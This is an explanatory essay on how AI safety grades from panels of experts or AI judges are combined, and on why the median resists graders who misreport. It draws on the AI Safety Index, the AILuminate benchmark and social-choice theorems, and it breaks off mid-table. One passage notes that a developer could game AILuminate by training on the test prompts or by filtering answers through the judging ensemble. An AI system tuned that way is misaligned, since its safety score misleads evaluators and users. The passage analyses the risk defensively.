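# Median Grading of AI Safety When Graders Have a Stake in the Result

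## Panels that grade AI safety, and what manipulating a grade means

An AI safety grade is a single mark (a letter, a word or a number) for how well an AI model, or the company that develops it, guards against harm. Most people who use such a grade cannot check the evidence behind it. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) wrote the grades in *AILUMINATE* for nontechnical readers deciding whether to release a system, buy it, or permit its use. Money depends on these decisions, so some people would like a high grade and others may want a low one.

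Usually, a panel of experts, auditors or AI models reviews the evidence, each member gives a grade, and the organiser combines the grades into one safety grade. The organiser can take the average or the median, which is the middle grade when all of them are put in order. Economists have a particular reason to recommend the median. A well-known theorem shows that, under certain assumptions about what graders want, the median gives no grader a reason to misreport. Two current schemes show what panels do in practice.

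### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a twice-yearly report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release and whether it publishes its whistleblowing policy. They sorted the indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities), existential safety (its plans for keeping control of far more capable systems), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

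The seven reviewers were six academics and the president of an advocacy group. The institute sent them the evidence on June 3, 2026, and each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. The letters stand for numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The grading sheets set absolute standards, so reviewers did not have to rank the companies. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within its domain.

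The institute then averaged the grades that reviewers gave a company in each domain to get its domain scores, and averaged those to get its overall score. Because not every reviewer graded every domain, a domain score may be based on fewer than seven grades. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate what the median would have been or see whether one reviewer's grade was far from the others.

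Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), which both got a C. Meta got a D+ (1.32), and the Chinese companies Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) each got a D-. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33) failed. The letters are consistent with giving each company the highest grade whose value its score reaches. By that rule, OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by about 0.02. One sentence in the results gives its grade as a C+, but the score table has a C.

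Under averaging, one reviewer could have closed that gap. If all seven had graded OpenAI in all six domains, each grade would have made up 1/42 of the overall score. One reviewer could then have lifted the company to a C+ by grading it one step higher, such as C+ instead of C, in about three domains. With fewer reviewers per domain, fewer steps would have been enough. Nothing suggests that any reviewer skewed a grade, but under a mean every grade moves the result slightly, which can be enough to change it near a cut-off.

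The institute selected panel members for "their domain expertise and absence of conflicts of interest", but the Index's grading section does not define a conflict or describe a check for one. The institute was more specific in its survey of the companies, where it asked about each outside evaluator's financial ties to the company, governance ties and any material commercial dependency. Readers would learn more from an equally detailed definition for the Index's own panel, though even a reviewer with no such ties may care what grade a company gets.

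### AILuminate

AILuminate is a benchmark, a fixed test given to many AI systems under the same conditions. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, runs it. The prompts are designed to draw harmful answers from a chat system in twelve hazard categories, from violent crime to bad medical or financial advice. Each language has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test.

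AI models do the judging here. An ensemble, meaning several models whose verdicts a further rule combines into one, labels each answer as violating or not violating a written standard. The share of violating answers is the system's score. MLCommons then divides that score by the score of a reference system:

relative ratio = (system's share of violating answers) ÷ (reference system's share of violating answers)

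The reference is a composite of the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, which Ghosh and colleagues define as those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When the two systems' scores differ, the worse one is used. A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded Very Good, between 0.5 and 1.5 is Good, from 1.5 up to 3 is Fair, and 3 or more is Poor. Only the top grade, Excellent, has an absolute threshold, set at 0.1% violating answers.

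If the reference system gives 240 violating answers to the 12,000 private prompts (2%), a system with 120 or fewer gets Very Good, one with 300 gets Good, one with 500 gets Fair, and one with 720 gets Poor. Excellent requires 12 or fewer. If a later reference system gave only 120 violating answers, the system with 300 would drop from Good to Fair without having changed. In the first English results, which cover models from 2024, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet as Very Good and GPT-4o as Good.

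MLCommons does not disclose how the ensemble combines its members' verdicts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule resembles a mean, a median or neither. To produce training data for the judging models, three people labelled each sampled answer and the majority label was used. Although nobody calls it a median, the majority label is the median of the three labels if 0 stands for a safe answer and 1 for a violating one.

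### Seven graders and a scale from 0 to 10

Real panels are awkward to reason about, since their grades are often secret and their scales uneven. A small invented panel makes the arithmetic visible. Seven graders assess one AI model on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the safest. A *grader* can be a person, an organisation or an AI model. Each one has an *honest grade*, the grade that the grader believes the evidence supports, and the seven honest grades are

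3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7.

Each grader reports a grade to the organiser, which may or may not be the honest one. The *final grade* is the single grade that the organiser computes from the seven reports. Three ways of computing it matter most:

- The *mean* is the sum divided by the number of graders. The sum here is 35, and 35 ÷ 7 = 5.
- The *median* is the middle report. In order, the fourth of the seven is 5.
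- A *trimmed mean* leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. Without the 3 and the 7, the other five add up to 25, and 25 ÷ 5 = 5.

While everyone reports honestly, the choice between the three makes no difference to this panel. It starts to matter when something goes wrong.

| What happens | Reported grades | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
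| All seven report honestly | 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The grader who believes 7 reports 10 | 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 10 | 5.43 | 5 | 5 |
| The grader who believes 3 reports 10 | 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 10 | 6 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Two graders who believe 7 replace the one at 3 and one at 4 | 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.2 |
| The developer hides a bad test result, and every honest grade rises by 1 | 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
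| One grader at 6 misreads a result and comes to believe 2 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4.43 | 4 | 4.4 |

### What people call manipulation

People use the word "manipulation" for at least three different acts, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

A grader misreports by believing one grade and reporting another in order to move the final grade. Economists usually call this manipulation, and the theorem on the median is about it. The table shows two cases. When the grader who believes 7 reports 10, the mean rises by almost half a point, but the median doesn't change because that grader was already above the middle. When the grader who believes 3 reports 10, the report moves from below the middle to above it, and the median and the mean both rise by a full point.

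**Choosing who grades.** Whoever picks the panel can choose people whose sincere views are already known to be favourable. In the fourth row of the table, replacing two severe graders with two mild ones raises the final grade from 5 to 6, although all seven graders report exactly what they believe. A rule that removes the reason to misreport can't prevent this, because no one is misreporting.

The companies graded in the AI Safety Index have no say in who reviews them. The Future of Life Institute chose the reviewers, and it kept nearly the same panel as in the previous edition, with one new member. This continuity makes it harder to tune the panel to a result, but one organisation still makes the choice. When AI models are the graders, whoever selects the models for the ensemble has the same power. The candidates that Ghosh and colleagues considered included two safety filters, Llama Guard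 from Meta and ShieldGemma from Google. AILuminate also grades chat systems from both companies. MLCommons has not published which models it chose.

**Shaping the evidence.** Someone can manipulate a grade by controlling which evidence the graders see, even if they are well chosen and sincere. In the table's fifth row, a developer withholds one bad test result, which raises every honest grade by a point and also raises the mean, the median and the trimmed mean.

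The Index is exposed to this because companies control what they disclose and the institute has to take their official statements as true, as it acknowledges in its limitations section. Only five of the nine companies answered its 35-question survey. Not answering can count slightly against a company, since answering the survey is one of the ten indicators under information sharing.

AILuminate gathers its own evidence by prompting the systems, so developers can't choose which evidence to disclose, but they could still manipulate the grade. A developer who knew the prompts could train a model to pass them. One who had the judging ensemble could use it to filter out exactly the answers it would mark as violating, and so get a perfect score with a system that isn't perfectly safe. MLCommons keeps the ensemble's details secret for that reason. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM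 Safety Benchmark* (2024), none of the systems in the first round had advance knowledge of the test prompts or access to the model that judged the answers.

A developer may also keep its system's grade from being published. MLCommons names three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified for one set of results but were omitted because their providers prohibit benchmarking or asked to be left out.

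### Honest error

A grade can also be wrong because a grader tried to report the truth and made a mistake, which differs from manipulation, where someone is trying to get the final grade they want. It may be impossible to tell the two apart from the numbers alone. In the last row of the table, a grader misreads a result and reports 2, but a grader who still believed 6 and wanted to hurt the developer could have reported the same 2. The mistake lowers the median by a full point and the mean by only 0.57. The median falls this far because the mistaken grade moves from above the median to below it, and the next grade down is a 4.

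Even without manipulation, AILuminate's judging models make many errors. Ghosh and colleagues report that these errors are the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, large enough that the margin around a system's score can span more than one grade. MLCommons tuned the ensemble to rarely pass a harmful answer as safe, and as a result it marks many harmless answers as unsafe. This bias is openly disclosed and favors caution, and much of it cancels out of the ratio because it also affects the reference system's score.

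Human reviewers also differ for innocent reasons. When the Index's panel assessed whistleblowing at the lowest-ranked companies, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. A wide spread of grades is therefore poor evidence of manipulation. A developer can also complain about its result without alleging manipulation. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* records that Mistral, asked about its last place, told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its way of developing models. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, and it objects to what the Index measures.

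The theorem on the median covers only misreporting, and even there the panel of seven seems to conflict with it, because the grader who believed 3 and reported 10 moved the median in the desired direction. If the median gives graders no reason to misreport, does it protect a safety grade from people who gain by the grade?

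## Strategy-proofness of the median

The grader who believed 3 and reported 10 raised the median from 5 to 6. This is compatible with the theorem, which is about the grade a grader wants, and that can differ from the grade they believe the evidence supports. A grader who believes the evidence supports 3 and wants the final grade to match it is worse off with a 6 than with a 5. A grader with the same belief who prefers the 6 must want a high grade for some other reason.

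### Peaks and single-peaked preferences

A grader's *peak* is the final grade the grader most wants. It can be the grader's honest grade, but a grader whose honest grade is 3 may have a peak of 10 if they own shares in the developer.

A grader has a *single-peaked preference* if, on each side of the peak, they always prefer a final grade nearer the peak to one farther away. Someone with a peak of 5 prefers 6 to 8, and 4 to 1. The definition doesn't restrict comparisons between grades on opposite sides of the peak, so two graders with a peak of 5 can disagree about whether 2 or 6 is better and both have single-peaked preferences. One may prefer 2 because they think it worse to overrate a dangerous model than to underrate it.

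Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, credits the idea, which predates the theorem, to Duncan Black. Black argued in 1948 that many collective choices, such as how much to spend on a public good, lie along one dimension, and that people's preferences over them have a single peak. He showed that with an odd number of voters, majority voting between pairs of alternatives selects the median peak.

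A rule for combining grades is *strategy-proof* if no grader can get a final grade they prefer by reporting anything other than their peak, whatever the others report. Graders then don't need to guess what their colleagues will do. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) note in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* that reporting the peak remains the best choice even for a grader who is wrong about the others.

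The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if people may have any preferences over three or more outcomes, the only strategy-proof rules that can produce every outcome are dictatorships, where one person's favourite always wins. If preferences are limited to single-peaked ones, the median is also strategy-proof.

### Why the median is strategy-proof

Suppose the number of graders is odd and one of them has peak *p*. Let *M* be the median when this grader reports *p* and the other reports are fixed at any values. Then more than half of the reports are at or below *M*, and more than half are at or above *M*.

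If *p* equals *M*, the grader already has the best possible final grade and can't improve on it.

If *p* is below *M*, the grader would like a lower final grade, but no report can bring it down. Any other report at or below *M* leaves the median unchanged, because more than half of the reports are still at or below *M* and more than half are still at or above it. A report above *M* either leaves the median unchanged or raises it, further from *p*.

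If *p* is above *M*, the same argument applies in reverse. Reports at or above *M* don't change the median, and a report below *M* can only lower it, which the grader doesn't want.

Put another way, reporting the peak always gives a grader the best final grade they can reach, given the other reports. In the panel of seven, the grader with peak 3 faces reports of 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7, and can reach any median from 5 to 6. The grader prefers 5 within that range, and gets it by reporting 3. The grader with peak 5 faces 3, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 7, can reach any median from 4 to 6, and gets exactly 5 by reporting it.

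Now suppose the grader with peak 3 exaggerates by reporting 0. The median stays at 5. The mean falls to 32 ÷ 7 ≈ 4.57, which is closer to 3, so exaggerating benefits the grader under the mean.

The trimmed mean discards the 0 along with the 7 and stays at 5. But if one of the graders with peak 4 reports 0 instead, the reports are 0, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7. The trimmed mean still discards the 0 and the 7, but it now includes the 3, which it would otherwise have dropped. It falls to 24 ÷ 5 = 4.8, which is closer to that grader's peak. Organisers often adopt trimmed means because they believe that trimming prevents strategic misreporting, a belief that Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) dispute in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*.

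The proof does not depend on the evidence about the AI model. A grader with a peak of 10 does best by reporting 10, even if that grader believes the evidence supports 3. A strategy-proof rule elicits peaks, which may not be honest grades.

### Moulin's theorem and phantom voters

The median is one of a family of strategy-proof rules that Moulin (1980) described in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*. Every rule in the family adds some fixed grades to the reported ones and takes the median of them all. Economists call the fixed grades *phantom voters* because they count like reports although no grader gave them. The organiser must set them before seeing any reports.

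Moulin assumed that preferences are single-peaked and that each person reports only a peak. He also required the rule to be anonymous, so that swapping two graders' reports doesn't change the final grade, and efficient, so that no other final grade would be better for some graders and worse for none. On a single scale, efficiency means that the final grade is always within the range of the peaks. The strategy-proof rules that meet these conditions are exactly the medians with fewer phantoms than graders. With *n* graders, any such rule can be written with exactly *n* − 1 phantoms, because adding one phantom at each end of the scale doesn't change the median.

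Seven graders therefore need six phantoms. If the graders report 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7, the final grade is the seventh number when all thirteen reports and phantoms are put in order.

| Where the six phantoms stand | Final grade | What the rule amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 0, three at 10 | 5 | The ordinary median |
| Two at 0, four at 10 | 6 | The third-highest report |
| All at 0 | 3 | The lowest report |
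| All at 10 | 7 | The highest report |
| All at 4 | 4 | A default of 4, unless every grader is above it or every grader is below it |
| At 1.43, 2.86, 4.29, 5.71, 7.14 and 8.57 | 5 | A median with evenly spaced phantoms |

Strategy-proofness alone doesn't single out the median. An organiser who wanted a cautious safety grade could choose the lowest report or a low default, and graders would still have no reason to misreport their peaks.

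Weymark explains that without efficiency, the theorem allows *n* + 1 phantoms. A panel of seven could then have eight phantoms at 5, which would make the final grade 5 whatever anyone reports. Nobody can manipulate that rule, but it is useless. Weymark also shows that efficiency makes one of Moulin's assumptions unnecessary. A strategy-proof and efficient rule depends only on the peaks, even if graders can report their entire preferences.

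### Balinski and Laraki's theorem

Moulin's theorem is about collective choice in general. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, started instead from juries that grade wines, skaters or pianists, and asked what a sensible grading method should look like. They set six conditions:

- Relabelling the competitors makes no difference except to the labels.
- Relabelling the graders makes no difference.
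- If all graders give the same grade, that is the final grade.
- Raising a report never lowers the final grade, and if every grader reports a higher grade, the final grade rises.
- A competitor's final grade depends only on that competitor's own grades.
- Small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the final grade.

Jennings and colleagues then define a rule as *strategy-proof in grading* if a grader whose report is above the final grade can't raise that grade by changing their report, and a grader whose report is below it can't lower it. Preferences don't appear in this definition, but they explain why it matches the usual one. If a rule broke the condition, a grader with some single-peaked preference could get a final grade they prefer by misreporting.

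According to Theorem 3 of the paper, the only rules meeting all these conditions are the *order functions*, which take the *k*th-highest report as the final grade for some fixed *k*. The median is the order function that takes the middle report.

In outline, the reasoning first shows that the final grade must always be one of the reported grades. Suppose the final grade were 5.2 and nobody had reported 5.2. Strategy-proofness implies that a grader who reported above 5.2 could switch to any other grade above it without changing the result, and the same applies to graders below. All seven could therefore raise their reports slightly without crossing 5.2, and the final grade would not change. (A grader at 10 could first move down a little to leave room, which also wouldn't change the result.) But the fourth condition requires the final grade to rise when every report rises, so 5.2 must have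 been one of the reports. The final grade must also always have the same place in the order, because a rule that switched from the third-highest report to the fourth-highest would make the final grade jump.

This excludes two of the rules in the table, the default of 4 and the evenly spaced phantoms. With all six phantoms at 4, the final grade would still be 4 if every grader raised their report by half a point. An organiser who accepts this behaviour can use Moulin's wider family of rules.

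Balinski and Laraki add that the theorem also holds without continuity, the last of the six conditions, and on scales with a limited number of grades, such as letters. Continuity need not be assumed because, as Jennings and colleagues show, a grader who moves a report by one point under a strategy-proof rule can never move the final grade by more than one point. Under order functions, a group of graders with single-peaked preferences also can't all gain by agreeing on false reports.

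Balinski and Laraki use other arguments to choose among the order functions, including one about how many graders can push a grade up or down. Another comes from Francis Galton, who in 1907 recommended the middle estimate because a majority would reject any other as too high or too low.

### Panels with an even number of graders

Galton also proposed averaging the two middle estimates when the number of voters is even, and many people still compute a median that way. Balinski and Laraki call this an error. Suppose six graders have peaks of 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The middle two, 5 and 6, average 5.5. If the grader with peak 5 reports 4, the middle two become 4 and 6, which average 5, so that grader gets exactly the result they prefer by misreporting.

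Always using the lower middle grade, or always using the upper one, removes the problem, since both are order functions. Balinski and Laraki choose the lower one because it rewards agreement. Suppose six graders all give one model a 5 and give another 3, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 7. The lower middle grades are 5 and 4, so the model with unanimous grades wins. With the upper middle grades, the second model would win by 6 to 5. For a safety grade, the lower middle grade is also the more cautious choice.

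Black let one of the voters break ties when their number was even. Moulin's rules need no tie-break, because *n* graders and *n* − 1 phantoms always make an odd total.

Not every AI Safety Index reviewer grades every domain, so some domains are likely to have an even number of grades, such as four or six. If the Index switched to medians, its organisers would have to say which of the two middle grades counts.

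### What strategic graders do under the mean

Under the mean, a grader can work out the best report directly. On a panel of seven, a final grade of *p* requires the reports to add up to 7*p*. If the other six add up to *T*, the ideal report is

7*p* − *T*,

or the nearest end of the scale if this is below 0 or above 10.

Suppose each of the seven graders does this calculation while expecting the other six to report honestly. For peaks of 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7, the results are −11, −3, −3, 5, 13, 13 and 21. The scale cuts these to

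0, 0, 0, 5, 10, 10, 10.

The mean of these reports is 35 ÷ 7 = 5, the same as before, but the reports are now a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no grader can do better by changing only their own report. Graders with peaks below 5 want a lower grade but are already reporting 0, and those with peaks above 5 want a higher grade but are already reporting 10. The middle grader, whose peak is 5, has the grade they want.

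Renault and Trannoy (2003) proved in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* that this pattern is general. When single-peaked voters choose a quantity by averaging, there is always an equilibrium, and all equilibria have the same outcome. Voters whose peaks are above the outcome vote for the maximum, and those whose peaks are below it vote for the minimum. Only a voter whose peak equals the outcome may vote for anything in between.

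They also found a formula for the outcome. With seven voters of equal weight, the outcome is the median of their seven peaks and six fixed numbers, at one seventh, two sevenths and so on up to six sevenths of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, these are the evenly spaced phantoms in the last row of the table. So when graders are strategic, the mean produces the same final grade that one of Moulin's strategy-proof medians produces when graders report their peaks honestly. In our panel that grade is 5.

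However, the individual grades have lost nearly all their information. The grader who believes 3 now looks the same as the two who believe 4, and a panel whose members differ by at most four points looks deeply divided. This matters to anyone who wants to know how much the experts disagree. If the organiser publishes only the average, as the AI Safety Index does, readers will see a 5 in either case.

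The final grade isn't always so close to the honest mean. Suppose the seven peaks are 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 9. The honest mean is 8.29 and the median is 9. In equilibrium, the five graders with peaks of 8 or 9 report 10 and the two with peaks of 7 report 0, which gives a mean of 50 ÷ 7 = 7.14. Two graders who differ only slightly from their colleagues have lowered the grade by more than a point, because graders with peaks near the top of the scale can lower their reports much further than they can raise them.

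Renault and Trannoy (2011) later found limits to this distortion in large groups. If the average peak is in the middle of the scale, the equilibrium is within roughly 0.2 of that average on a 0-to-1 scale, or about two points on ours.

Renault and Trannoy nevertheless saw an advantage in averaging. If four graders have a peak of 8 and three have a peak of 2, the median is 8 and the three low grades do not affect it. Under the mean, the strategic outcome is 40 ÷ 7 = 5.71. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model might well want three serious warnings out of seven to affect the grade. The median resists exaggeration because it does not depend on how far away a report is, even when the report is sincere.

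In their model, voters know each other's peaks, which members of a safety panel usually don't. But to exaggerate successfully, a grader often needs to know only whether the final grade will be well above or well below their own peak. The published scores from a previous edition may reveal that.

### Laboratory experiments

Experiments can test whether people exaggerate under the mean and report truthfully under the median. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) had participants vote on the quantity of a public good, which was set at the mean of the votes. The experimenters assigned the participants' preferences, so they could check whether each vote was truthful. According to Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, this experiment and one by Louis and colleagues fit the theory's prediction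 of extreme votes when there is a single quantity to decide and the best strategy is easy to see.

Puppe and Rollmann ran their own comparison with 120 participants in Karlsruhe in 2015. Groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. Each participant received a preferred division, called a peak, and earned more the closer the result came to it. A perfect match paid 2 euros per round, and a result that differed by 10 units, summed over the three projects, paid about 64 cents. Half of the sessions used the mean, and the other half used a *normalized median*, which takes the median proposal for each project and then scales the three figures to add up to 100. For each set of peaks, participants played five rounds knowing only their own peak and then three rounds knowing everyone's.

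The researchers counted how often the result was the one that truthful votes would have produced.

| Rule and information | Results matching truthful votes |
|---|---|
| Mean, all rounds | 0% |
| Normalized median, all rounds | 13.54% |
| Normalized median, only own peak known | 7.22% |
| Normalized median, all peaks known | 24.07% |

Of the 288 results under each rule, 39 were matches under the median and none were under the mean. These counts are for whole groups, and one untruthful vote out of five can be enough to prevent a match. The share of individuals who voted truthfully was also higher under the median, but lower than Puppe and Rollmann had expected from the theory.

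The normalized median is not strategy-proof, so this isn't a clean test of the theorem. In one set of peaks, a participant who wanted to divide the money 20, 20 and 60 could get that division by proposing 35, 35 and 30 if everyone else was truthful, because the false proposal changed the scaling. No participant managed to exploit this, and the trick is hard to find. In two of the four sets of peaks, truthful voting by everyone was an equilibrium, and 37 of the 39 matching results came from those two.

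Even there, many people didn't vote truthfully. The participant whose peak was the median for every project mostly did, but others often cast untruthful votes that left them no worse off as long as the rest were truthful. The same thing can happen on a panel with a single grade. If the other six graders report honestly, the median is 5 whether the grader with peak 3 reports 0, 3 or 5, so that grader has no incentive either to misreport or to be accurate. All seven graders reporting 9 is also an equilibrium, because none of them can change the result alone.

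Experts who grade AI models may report more honestly than participants with invented preferences, since professional pride gives them a reason to be accurate. Still, the experiment shows that people don't always report honestly under a rule that makes lying useless. The median did produce better results for participants than the mean, reaching the division with the highest total payoff 13.19% of the time, compared with 0% for the mean.

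### From ratings of AI outputs to safety grades

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) have already recommended the median for judging AI. They consider people who rate a chatbot's answers from 0 to 10 so that developers can train it to give answers people rate highly. In their example, one evaluator thinks an answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. If the evaluator reports 3, the mean is 5. Reporting 0 lowers the mean to 4, which is closer to the evaluator's own rating. The median is 6 either way, so exaggerating doesn't help.

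Conitzer and colleagues say that misreporting never helps an evaluator whose only goal is to bring the median closer to their own true rating. This assumption about the evaluator's goal may be reasonable for someone who rates a single chatbot answer and has no further connection with it. It needs more support when a grade affects whether a company can sell its product.

Balinski and Laraki consider single-peaked preferences "a reasonable assumption for most judges who grade", but they write that judges' real motives are unknown and change from one competition to the next. Judges may care about grading honestly for its own sake, or about whether their colleagues grade honestly. Some have outside reasons, as did a figure skating judge at the 2002 Olympics whom the paper mentions.

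For the median to give an honest safety grade, then, the strategy-proofness theorem needs help from several assumptions about the graders and the people around them. The full argument has five premises:

1. Graders care only about this one final grade.
2. Their preferences over it are single-peaked.
3. Each grader's peak is that grader's honest grade.
4. A grader's honest grade does not depend on what the other graders know.
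5. Nobody with a stake in the grade picks the panel or the evidence.

Under the first two premises, a grader never loses by reporting their peak, and under the third, those reports are honest grades. The fourth lets each grader decide on an honest grade without first learning what the others have seen. If the fifth also holds and graders report their peaks, the final grade is the median of what an independently chosen panel believes after seeing evidence that no interested party has selected.

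## Graders who gain from a high or a low grade

A grader with a financial stake in the result can satisfy the second premise, that their preference over final grades has a single peak, but violate the third, that this peak is their honest grade. No method of combining the reports can make a grader's preferred grade match their honest one.

### Inflators and deflators

An *interested grader* gains from a higher or a lower final grade, regardless of the evidence. An *inflator* is an interested grader who wants the final grade as high as possible, and a *deflator* is one who wants it as low as possible.

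On the scale from 0 to 10, an inflator prefers 10 to 9, 9 to 8, and so on down to 0. This preference is single-peaked because the inflator likes grades less the further they are below the peak at 10. A deflator has the reverse preference, with its peak at 0.

The theorem on the median therefore holds for both. Reporting the peak is a *dominant strategy*, which means it does at least as well as any other report, whatever the other graders do. So the inflator reports 10 and the deflator reports 0. The grader in the panel of seven who believed 3 and reported 10 acted as an inflator would. A report of 6 would have raised the median just as far, but 10 is the best choice whatever the other graders report.

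Under the median, the inflator truthfully reports the grade they want the AI model to get, rather than the grade they think it deserves. The organiser therefore learns nothing about the model from the report. If new evidence lowered the inflator's honest grade from 3 to 1, they would still report 10.

Graders who inflate their grades can raise the median only if their honest grades are at or below it.

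Balinski and Laraki gave a separate argument for the median when judges simply want a grade to go up or down. If the rule takes the *k*th-highest of *n* reports, *n* − *k* + 1 judges can raise the final grade and *k* can lower it. With seven judges, the median lets four raise the grade and four lower it, so the chance that a judge picked at random can move the grade in the direction they want is at most 4 in 7. If the rule takes the highest report, all seven can raise the grade, so the chance is 7 in 7 if they all want to. Under the mean, every judge can move the grade either way unless their report is at an end of the scale. For an odd number of judges, the median is the only rule that keeps the worst-case chance as low as possible.

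The recommendation is modest, since four judges out of seven is still a majority. It is also based on how many judges can move the grade rather than how far they can move it, and the distance matters more when a panel has several inflators.

### A grader who wants two points more

Pure inflators may be uncommon among professional evaluators, because an evaluator who gave everyone a 10 would soon lose the reputation that clients pay for. A more moderate inflator might want the final grade to be two points above the honest one, enough to please a client without attracting suspicion.

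This grader's preference is also single-peaked, with the peak at the honest grade plus 2, or at 10 if that exceeds 10. Under the median, a grader whose honest grade is 3 reports 5, and one whose honest grade is 5 reports 7. These reports do contain evidence about the model. An organiser who knew that a grader always added two points could subtract them to recover the honest grade, unless the report was 10, which could come from an honest grade of 8, 9 or 10. In practice, an organiser is unlikely to know how much each grader adds.

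If all seven graders add two points, the reports are 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9, and the median rises from 5 to 7. The spread doesn't change and no single report stands out, so a reader can't tell from the reports whether the graders inflated their grades or sincerely graded better evidence.

The mean can even lead to a more honest report here, though only by luck. Suppose only the grader whose honest grade is 3 wants a result two points higher, and the other six report honestly. The honest mean is already 5, the result this grader wants, so their best report under the mean is 3.

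### A grader who dislikes lying

Many people would be uncomfortable giving a grade they don't believe, even if they would gain from it. Balinski and Laraki allow for this discomfort, and for judges who manipulate a result "for extraneous reasons". They admit that judges' motives and beliefs are "all completely unknown and change from one competition to another".

For that reason they don't build their methods on any particular account of what judges want. They maintain that the methods are strategy-proof for large classes of reasonable motives and resist manipulation best when they are not. A grader who profits from a high grade but dislikes lying shows what can happen outside those classes. Suppose this grader's satisfaction is

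*g* × (final grade) − *c* × (distance between the report and the honest grade).

Here *g* is what each extra point on the final grade is worth to the grader, and *c* is the discomfort the grader feels for each point of misreporting.

Suppose a grader believes the grade should be 3 and knows that the others will report 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7. Any report up to 5 leaves the median at 5. A report of 6 raises it to 6, so the grader must lie by three points to raise the median by one. That is worthwhile only if *g* is more than three times *c*. Even then the grader reports 6 rather than 10, because a bigger lie would not raise the median further.

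The grader who believes 5 can get the same gain with a one-point lie, so *g* only has to exceed *c* for the lie to be worthwhile. The graders who believe 6 and 7 can't raise the median, and they dislike lying, so they grade honestly.

The table compares the four kinds of grader under the median, when the other six report honestly.

| What the grader wants | If the grader believes 3 | If the grader believes 5 |
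|---|---|---|
| The honest grade | Reports 3, final grade 5 | Reports 5, final grade 5 |
| The highest possible grade | Reports 10, final grade 6 | Reports 10, final grade 6 |
| The honest grade plus 2 | Reports 5, final grade 5 | Reports 7, final grade 6 |
| A high grade, but dislikes lying (*g* = 2*c*) | Reports 3, final grade 5 | Reports 6, final grade 6 |

The grader in the last row has no dominant strategy, since their best report depends on what the others report. The theorem doesn't cover this grader because they care about their own report as well as the final grade, which violates the first premise.

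Without that protection, the median can do worse than the mean. Under the mean of seven grades, each point of misreporting adds only one seventh of a point to the result, so a grader gains from lying only if *g* is more than seven times *c*. If *g* is five times *c*, the grader whose honest grade is 3 lies under the median but not under the mean.

Uncertainty about the other reports can reverse this. If the grader thinks a three-point lie has only a one-in-three chance of raising the median by a point, the lie is worthwhile only when *g* is more than nine times *c*. An organiser who relies on graders' dislike of lying therefore has good reason to keep reports secret until everyone has submitted. Graders covered by the theorem would report their peaks whether or not the reports were secret.

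### Preferences with two peaks

The second premise can fail too. For example, an evaluator who depends on publicity gets news coverage for a perfect or disastrous safety grade, but none for a 5. This evaluator likes 10 best, 0 almost as much, and 5 least, so the preference has two peaks, one at each end of the scale.

For example, suppose the evaluator's satisfaction is the distance of the final grade from 5, plus half a point if the grade is above 5. A grade of 10 then gives a satisfaction of 5.5, a 0 gives 5, and a 5 gives 0.

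Now suppose the other six graders report 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. If the evaluator reports 10, the favourite grade, the median is 6, which is worth 1.5. If the evaluator reports 0, the median is 3, which is worth 2. The evaluator does better by misreporting the favourite because no report can raise the median above 6, and a 3 is more striking than a 6.

If the two middle colleagues had reported 4 and 7 instead of 3 and 6, the evaluator would have had to choose between final grades of 4 and 7, and reporting 10 would have been better. The evaluator therefore has to guess what the others will report. The honest grade doesn't affect this choice, and readers can't tell from the report which grade the evaluator wants most.

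### Who wants which grade

Some graders with a stake in an AI's result gain from a high grade and others from a low one, and which they prefer also depends on what the scale measures. A high safety grade is good news, but so, usually, is a low dangerous-capability score, which measures how well a model can do something harmful such as hacking. The table shows which grades five groups would favor if nothing restrained them from following their interests.

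| Who | Safety grade they would want | Dangerous-capability score they would want |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | High | Usually low, but high if the result impresses customers or investors |
| An evaluator who depends on the developer's fees or access | High | Whatever the developer wants |
| An evaluator who gains from alarm | Low | High |
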